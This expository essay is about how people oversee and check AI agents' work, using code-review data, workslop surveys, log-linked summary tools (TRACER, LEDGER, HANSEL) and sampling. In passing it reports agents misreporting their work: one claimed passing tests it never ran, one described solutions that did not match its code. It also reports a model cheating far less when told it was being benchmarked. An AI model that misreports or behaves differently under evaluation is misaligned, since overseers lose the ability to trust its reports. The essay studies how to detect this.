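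The gap in those five projects arose at the approval step. Reviewers responded to 89% of the agents' pull requests and 95% of people's, but they approved the agents' requests much less often, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the change. After approval, projects merged 95% of the agents' requests and 96% of people's. In one project, crewAI, a deletion of code stalled when it came from a bot's account, but maintainers merged the same deletion when it came from a person. The difference must have come from who proposed it or how they followed it up.

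Reviewers seem to accept agents' larger code changes less readily than smaller ones, which isn't what one would expect if sheer volume impressed them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues, who found that projects merged agents' larger changes less often, and that many rejected requests failed because reviewers abandoned them. Larger changes may contain more errors, take longer to read or do more than anyone asked for, and acceptance records don't show which of these reasons explains the lower merge rate. They do show that size is no advantage overall in code review, where a reviewer has to take responsibility for every line that goes in. The purchasing manager may react differently, because she doesn't have to take responsibility for every page of a report.

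### Hours spent on other people's AI output

Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from surveys, and companies with a commercial interest ran or paid for the best-known ones. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* defines "workslop" as AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance, such as a slick presentation or a lengthy report. BetterUp, which sells coaching and training to employers, surveyed 1,150 US desk workers with the Stanford Social Media Lab in September 2025. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the past month, and they needed about two hours on average to deal with each piece. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level (Fortune, 2025).

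AB magazine reports that the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender had not used AI. Poor work from colleagues took up time before language models existed. If 20 minutes is the right comparison, counting the full two hours as time lost to workslop overstates the loss about sixfold.

Workslop surveys also can't show that polish and length fool people, because respondents could report only work that they had recognised as poor and suspected of coming from an AI. If the purchasing manager accepted the 30-page supplier report and ordered the film, she would answer that she had received no workslop. The surveys may therefore miss the most important cases and include some bad reports that colleagues wrote without AI. In later surveys, which ran until March 2026, BetterUp found that 55% of Canadian desk workers admitted to sending workslop and 44% said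 they had received it. The difference could mean that recipients overlook some of it, although one sender can also reach several people, and one recipient can hear from several senders.

Glean, which sells software that connects AI models to a company's documents, surveyed 6,000 people in the US, UK and Australia about their use of AI. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) reports that workers said AI saved them 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours a week making it usable. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes only 2.2 of those 6.4 hours to supervising output. Another 2.3 went on giving the AI background information, a task that Glean's product is meant to reduce. In the same survey, 41% of people who used AI said they sometimes delivered work that they could not explain if asked. The hours are people's own estimates, which can be quite inaccurate.

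Two surveys of software developers suggest that people believe in checking AI output more than they practise it. In *The Illusion of Relief* (2026), 89% of respondents agreed that people should remain in control of final decisions, but only 52% said experts individually reviewed the AI's output. More than half said AI saved them at least four hours a week, and 36% said repeated attempts with it created more review work. In *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 73% of frequent AI users said they were producing more code, but 67% saw no improvement in how often their code passed its tests.

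Checking may also be tiring because nobody knows when it is complete. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who observes that people can usually tell when something they are making is done. Someone checking another's work doesn't know whether it contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. The manager could verify 40 registration numbers in the supplier report, find them all correct, and still not know whether to stop.

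### Rankings of people who use AI

An employee at Meta started the company's token leaderboard as a personal project. Munis (2026) reports that it tracked token use across a workforce of more than 85,000. It listed the top 250 users, who did not include chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and gave them titles such as "Token Legend".

Amazon's reasons for closing its leaderboard are in dispute. The company said that the ranking had achieved its goal of getting employees to use AI. Employees told 404 Media that they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Some admitted to cheating, one after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Fortune reports that Amazon senior vice-president Dave Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", and that Uber spent its whole AI budget for 2026 within months. Some companies kept their rankings. A Salesforce employee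 told 404 Media that staff expected their AI use to affect their performance ratings, if it didn't already.

The employee who cheated to avoid looking idle resembles the uninformed fund managers in Dasgupta and Prat's model, who trade because they would lose their jobs if they didn't. The rankings are limited evidence about trust, because they ranked people by their use of AI, and Amazon says the purpose was to spread a new tool. A manager could want everyone to try it without believing that the heaviest users did the best work. The cheating, which happened within months, does confirm Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction about paying for what is easy to count.

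### How a biology laboratory checks

Oversight by subject experts can be quite different from reading a report. Passi and Singh observed biologists and computer scientists who were testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the results, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents work.

The team also argued about how much of the method to include in the instructions. Detailed instructions might give away the solution, so success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. With sparse instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method itself, which made its wrong assumptions easier to see. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions and used fewer tokens, although the lead researcher had expected it to explore more and produce more output. In the earlier experiment, token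 use rose when the task descriptions were shortened, so the amount of activity is a poor guide even to how much the agent had to work out for itself.

For one task, an agent had to use video to classify each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher began with a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines moved together, something had already gone wrong and he would have no reason to read further. The next plot showed a leg's speed, with a dotted line at the cut-off, so he could see which movements the agent should count as swing.

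These plots took seconds to read, however long the agent's log grew. They worked because the researcher knew how flies walk and had chosen a picture that would make a mistake visible. The purchasing manager could do something similar by asking for the factory address of each recommended supplier and ignoring the other 29 pages, but she would have to suspect that she needed to check factories and offices.

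Even the expert's plots could fail to show an error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list as zero, while MATLAB, which scientists also use, numbers it as one. An agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame of video. The program still runs without an error message, and in the plots the legs still alternate and the curve appears to cross the dotted line in the right place. But if a leg changed between stance and swing every ten frames, one label in ten would be wrong.

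## Proposals for honest summaries of agent work

The lead researcher in the biology laboratory knew enough about flies to choose plots in which most errors would show. Other overseers often know less about the task, and they depend on the agent's own account to tell them where to look. The failures described so far suggest six things that such an account should contain:

- the result for each requirement, with the requirement in the principal's own words
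- anything that failed or that the agent did not attempt
- the assumptions the agent made where the request left a gap
- the checks that actually ran, and what they covered
- any action that nobody can undo
- a link from each claim to the log entry that supports it

A summary could list irreversible commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it, in very little space. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of tool calls matched a pattern for such commands, or about one for every five sessions. Software could list them straight from the log, so a developer wouldn't have to rely on the agent to mention them. However, a pattern for commands would miss other irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a supplier.

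Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich distinguish claims about an action ("I edited the file") from claims about an outcome ("all tests pass"). Outcome claims made up 32% of the claims they extracted. A link to the edit is enough to support the first kind, but an outcome claim needs a link to the action that verified it. They suggest that a display could mark every outcome claim that has no such action in the log. Such a display would have flagged the agent's report of passing tests when it had only searched the test files.

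It can be hard to tell from a result what an agent assumed. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed that their web agent made opposite assumptions about the same kind of family depending on how a website was built, and nobody could tell this from the two totals. On the Seattle Children's Museum website, which shows all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State. It consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere when it used the Seattle Aquarium website, which has a box for residents to tick.

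People also want to know what an agent looked for and didn't find. One participant in the same research ranked the specification display first because it was the only one that showed this. The final interface marked each requirement as completed, unknown or contradicted, so "no price found" looked different from "price too high".

### The supplier report on half a page

The agent in the supplier search misread a requirement and didn't detect the error, so a fair test of the format is a summary it could have written without correcting that error. It might summarize its 30 pages in the following table and notes.

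| Requirement, in the manager's words | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Log entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-contact certificate | Number is in the issuer's database | Number is in the issuer's database | Number is in the issuer's database | 112, 146, 203 |
| Delivery within three weeks | 10 working days | 2 weeks | 15 working days | 118, 151, 209 |
| Orders under half a tonne | Minimum 200 kg | Minimum 300 kg | Minimum 250 kg | 119, 153, 210 |
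| Price below the ceiling | 4% below | 9% below | 2% below | 124, 160, 215 |
| Production in the EU | Registered office in Rotterdam | Registered office in Milan | Registered office in Gdańsk | 31, 58, 90 |

- Failed or not attempted: four other firms publish no prices, and the agent dropped them without asking for quotes.
- Assumptions: none.
- Checks: the agent compared the certificate numbers with the issuers' databases. Everything else comes from company registers and the firms' own websites.
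- Irreversible actions: none. The agent sent no messages and placed no orders.

The manager can now see "registered office" beside "production in the EU" without opening any links. She also learns that the agent ignored four firms that might have qualified. The note on assumptions is wrong, but the table still shows the misreading.

This works only because the table quotes her requirement and states what the agent found. If the agent had reworded the requirement as "EU-based", or had filled the last row with ticks like those in the interface that helped people find errors faster, the error would have been invisible again.

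A short summary can still leave out the step that determines whether its result is correct. If the agent had incorrectly converted a price per roll into a price per kilogram, the manager couldn't tell from "4% below" alone that the figure was wrong. The manager would have to open entry 124 to check, and the link would have to lead to the calculation.

### Tying each claim to the log

An agent that writes its report first and looks for sources afterwards can easily attach a link that doesn't support the sentence. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write a record along with each sentence. The model answers questions about images using seven tools, including a text reader, a calculator and a web search. Each record names the tool call, the part of its result that supports the sentence, and whether the sentence quotes the result, condenses it or draws an inference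 from it.

A checker then tests whether the call took place, whether the cited evidence really appears in its result, and whether that evidence supports the sentence in the stated way. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward is

reward = correct × traceable × (w₀ + w₁ × calls cited / calls made)

"Correct" and "traceable" are each either 0 or 1, and one bad record makes the whole answer untraceable. The final term lowers the reward for tool calls that support nothing in the answer. If both weights were 0.5, a correct and traceable answer that cited 15 of 400 calls would receive a reward of 0.52, and one that cited 15 of 20 would receive 0.88. This term could discourage useful work, because a search that rules out a bad supplier lowers the reward unless the answer cites it.

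On 2,550 test questions, a model trained on ordinary tool use answered 70.9% correctly and made 4,949 tool calls. Training it on answers with records raised accuracy to 73.6% and reduced calls to 4,034, and reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 78.2% and reduced calls to 3,486. The records may not account for all of the last gain, since Yu and colleagues did not train a model on correctness alone for comparison. But removing either the traceability or the citation part of the reward lowered accuracy by three to four percentage points.

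These tests measured the model's accuracy and whether another language model judged its records valid. No person used the records to look for errors. Yu and colleagues also warn that a valid record proves only that the evidence supports the sentence, not that the model relied on that evidence.

In the supplier search, an agent that wrote "Firm A produces in the EU" would cite the firm's registered office in Rotterdam and label the claim an inference. A good checker should reject that claim. However, "Firm A has its registered office in Rotterdam" would pass every test, because it is true and supported by the register. Linking claims to evidence doesn't establish that they answer the request, so the summary also needs to state the requirement beside them.

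Other proposals leave the working agent unchanged and build the links from its log. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands and results. Ordinary software sorts these into records, each with a pointer to the original. A second language model then groups the records into pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspecting, executing and validating. It also adds labelled connections, for example that a patch is "checked by" a test or that a table "supports" a claim. A reviewer can follow these connections from a claim in the final message back to the file or output behind it.

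In one of the paper's two worked examples, an agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, to find the shortest path through a given list of points. Only after its first version passed its tests did the agent look up how the library handles missing points, add a safeguard and write another test. The agent's final message mentioned a single passing run, but the graph shows which test covered which behaviour.

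Kim, Miao and Liu present only examples and do not test whether reviewers catch more errors. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) is also a proposal, for scientific agents that run experiments and draft papers. It proposes storing every scientific claim in a machine-readable format, with its evidence and a record of how somebody verified it. Its examples of failures include a claim that cites the wrong evidence and a claim of novelty that depends on an unstated rule.

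### When a second model writes the summary

A separate model could write the whole summary from the log. It would have no plan of its own to rely on in place of the log, and could report that a test never ran. But a second model can also be wrong. *LEDGER* uses one to build its graph and acknowledges that the groups and connections may be incomplete, unstable or wrong. It keeps the original records on screen so that a reviewer can tell the agent's mistakes from mistakes in the graph. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used to match claims with logs was often too lenient.

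A second model helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent misreads one requirement in ten, and a second model reads the manager's original request and also misreads one in ten. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same requirement 1% of the time. If the second model repeats 60% of the agent's misreadings, perhaps because the two had similar training, this rises to 6%. And if the second model sees only the agent's version of the request ("find three EU-based suppliers"), it can't detect that the agent misread the original.

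The second model could instead write the case against the agent's answer, since a small experiment suggested that seeing arguments on both sides makes people less lenient. If the next reader is an AI judge, labels that connect each piece of evidence to its subject are more important, since they reduced false rejections in the restaurant experiment.

### Reopening the pages an agent used

Many log entries are useless for checking an agent's answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) reviewed 96 runs by web agents and marked the steps that someone would need to see to check the answer. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, but only 3.1 were needed. The rest were failed attempts, loading and scrolling, blocked pages and abandoned searches.

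Their system first converts the log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its stated reasoning, its action and the web address. It groups consecutive steps on the same page. A language model then receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the list, and picks out the pages that led to the answer. The system reopens those pages as live websites, restores the filters and search terms the agent used, and highlights the relevant parts in red. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent had searched in Highland Park, a different city. The user can see the wrong location on the page and correct it there without restarting the search.

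Zhang and colleagues tested this on 14 people, who each judged eight answers, four of which were wrong. With both interfaces, participants could read the agent's steps and use the web. The ordinary interface also linked to the pages the agent had visited. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Ordinary interface | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
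| Right answers that people kept | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Average time when people ended up with the right answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

People were clearly faster and much more confident with HANSEL, but the differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested produced a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues report only overall confidence, so it is unclear whether people also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. They did see some participants check that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accept the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

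The selection of pages can also mislead. The model missed 14% of the pages that the researchers had marked as evidence. It also sometimes highlighted text that was not on the page, because it mistook its own reasoning for the page's content. Since it looks for the pages that led to the agent's answer and is instructed to leave out abandoned plans, it could easily omit a page that would have led to a better answer. It might leave out the four suppliers without published prices, for example.

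Missing evidence can be informative, though. When one agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from memory and visited no relevant page. HANSEL would have no evidence to display, which might make a user suspicious of an answer that looked fine in text.

Links to evidence help only if readers open them. HANSEL's users looked at the evidence pages in all 56 trials, usually straight after reading the answer, but a researcher was present and had asked for correct answers. Some participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study skipped screenshots when several supported the same point. The half-page supplier table partly avoids this problem by stating each finding in the text, so a reader who opens no links still sees the words "registered office".

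### What developers ask of their models

AI developers require truthful reports from their models in fairly general terms. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists honesty and transparency among the five values behind the spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means that a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

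The word "does" covers reports of completed work, so an agent that claims to have run a test it never ran would break the rule. But the supplier agent would not clearly break it by reporting that it had verified all five requirements, because it had verified them as it understood them. Faithfulness to human intent, another value in the same document, applies more directly to its mistake. Truthfulness also doesn't determine what a summary must include, so a report can be true in every sentence and still omit the one assumption that matters.

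*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec, which includes default behaviour on honesty and factuality. A general score from such tests is not a substitute for comparing an agent's claims with its log. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes agentic safety tests, which examine whether the model assists with malicious requests or follows hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads. These tests are not a substitute either, because an agent could pass them and still exaggerate what it had finished.

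Scores from different dates may not be comparable either. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and added the model's results on the new versions to an appendix. Anthropic also leaves part of the job to customers. Its *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists progress updates and final reports among the behaviours developers can adjust through their instructions.

A small independent test illustrates how hard it is to measure honest reporting. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher posting as peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt models to cheat. An automated grader flagged about 10% of the runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Although peralice was looking for cheating, they skimmed the flagged runs and at first thought the grader had made mistakes, because the model's description of its solutions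 sounded honest. But the code used slightly different numbers from those in the description, which changed what the solutions did.

In one task, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version (57% to 53%). If reporting changes in the same way, a model's reports could look more honest in a developer's tests than they are in ordinary use. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

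### Scoring outcomes and checking samples

If developers or users reward volume, agents have a reason to produce more, even when the summary format is good. One remedy is to score outcomes instead. The manager could judge the supplier agent by how many of its recommended firms pass her own check, and ignore the number of profiles and tool calls. Developers could also score outcomes in training, as Yu and colleagues did by giving no reward for a wrong answer, however many tools the model had used.

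But outcomes can take a long time to appear, and a result can be correct by luck, as in the analysis based on a single fly. That is a good reason to demand traceable evidence as well as a correct result.

Checking a random sample is quicker than waiting for the outcome, and the work doesn't grow with the length of the report. If one claim in ten is wrong, a random sample of 29 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong claim, whether the report makes 300 claims or 30,000:

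1 − 0.9²⁹ = 0.95

An overseer who finds an error in a sample of the report's claims can send the report back instead of trying to find every error. She has to choose the claims after the agent has finished and without its help, or it could take extra care over those it expected her to check. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare errors. If only one claim in 100 is wrong, checking 29 claims gives her a 25% chance of finding an error.

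A simple random sample would often miss the misread requirement. If only three of the supplier report's 300 claims concern production in the EU, a sample of 29 has about a 26% chance of including any of them. The manager would do better to pick one firm at random for each of the five requirements, because those five checks would be certain to cover the misread one. She would also have to look beyond the log, which would only confirm that Firm A has its office in Rotterdam. Phoning the firm to ask where it makes its film would be more useful.

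### Limits on what people submit

Academic institutions have started to limit volume directly. Their rules apply to people who use AI rather than to agents, but the problem is similar because AI has made papers much easier to produce. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the preprint server arXiv explains why it limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv calls the limit a stopgap.

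Submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reports in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At two papers each, that would take at least 21,076 submitters, so a few prolific people can't account for the total. One month is too short to judge the rule, and the number might have risen further without it. But a limit on each person can't hold down the total if more people submit, and it doesn't separate good papers from thin ones.

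STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will also test the authors. The programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee allows each author up to five submissions and publishes them under the authors' names. Every submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

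The video comes closer than the numerical limit to meeting Spence's condition for a useful signal, because explaining a proof is harder for someone who doesn't understand it. Publishing the names gives authors a reputation to lose. Neither rule kept the number of submissions down. In November 2026 the public list showed 1,665, compared with about 800 for the previous two editions. A limit of five is generous for most researchers, so the increase is little evidence of what a stricter limit would do.

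A third approach limits what the judge considers. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a group of theory faculty who ask hiring committees to weigh at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Additional recent papers would then help only a little, by giving the candidate more to choose from.

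For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is a limit on the length of the report, with the full log still available. This would save the overseer time, but a length limit alone could make reports more misleading, because an agent could fill its half page with confident claims and leave out what it failed to check. Similarly, training with a length penalty made one small model overconfident. The limit would therefore also need rules about content.

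### Mathematics that a computer can check

Volume matters much less when software can check the work itself. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

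Such a program checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows from the last. A confident tone or a long introduction doesn't affect the result. A shortage of reviewers' time therefore no longer prevents anyone from confirming the proofs in roughly 325 manuscripts. For the other 400 or so, somebody still has to read the argument or write the code.

The number of manuscripts is also a poor measure of what the model can do. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It made progress on 372 of them, about 9%, and produced 722 manuscripts, nearly two for each of those 372. This could still be a remarkable result, but an honest summary would give the number of problems received and the number with progress before the number of manuscripts.

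A proof checker also can't decide whether a theorem is new, interesting or useful, or whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians asked about. If the code defines a term too narrowly, the checker may correctly accept a proof of an easier statement. Somebody who knows the problem has to compare the two statements, just as the purchasing manager has to compare "registered office in Rotterdam" with "production in the EU".
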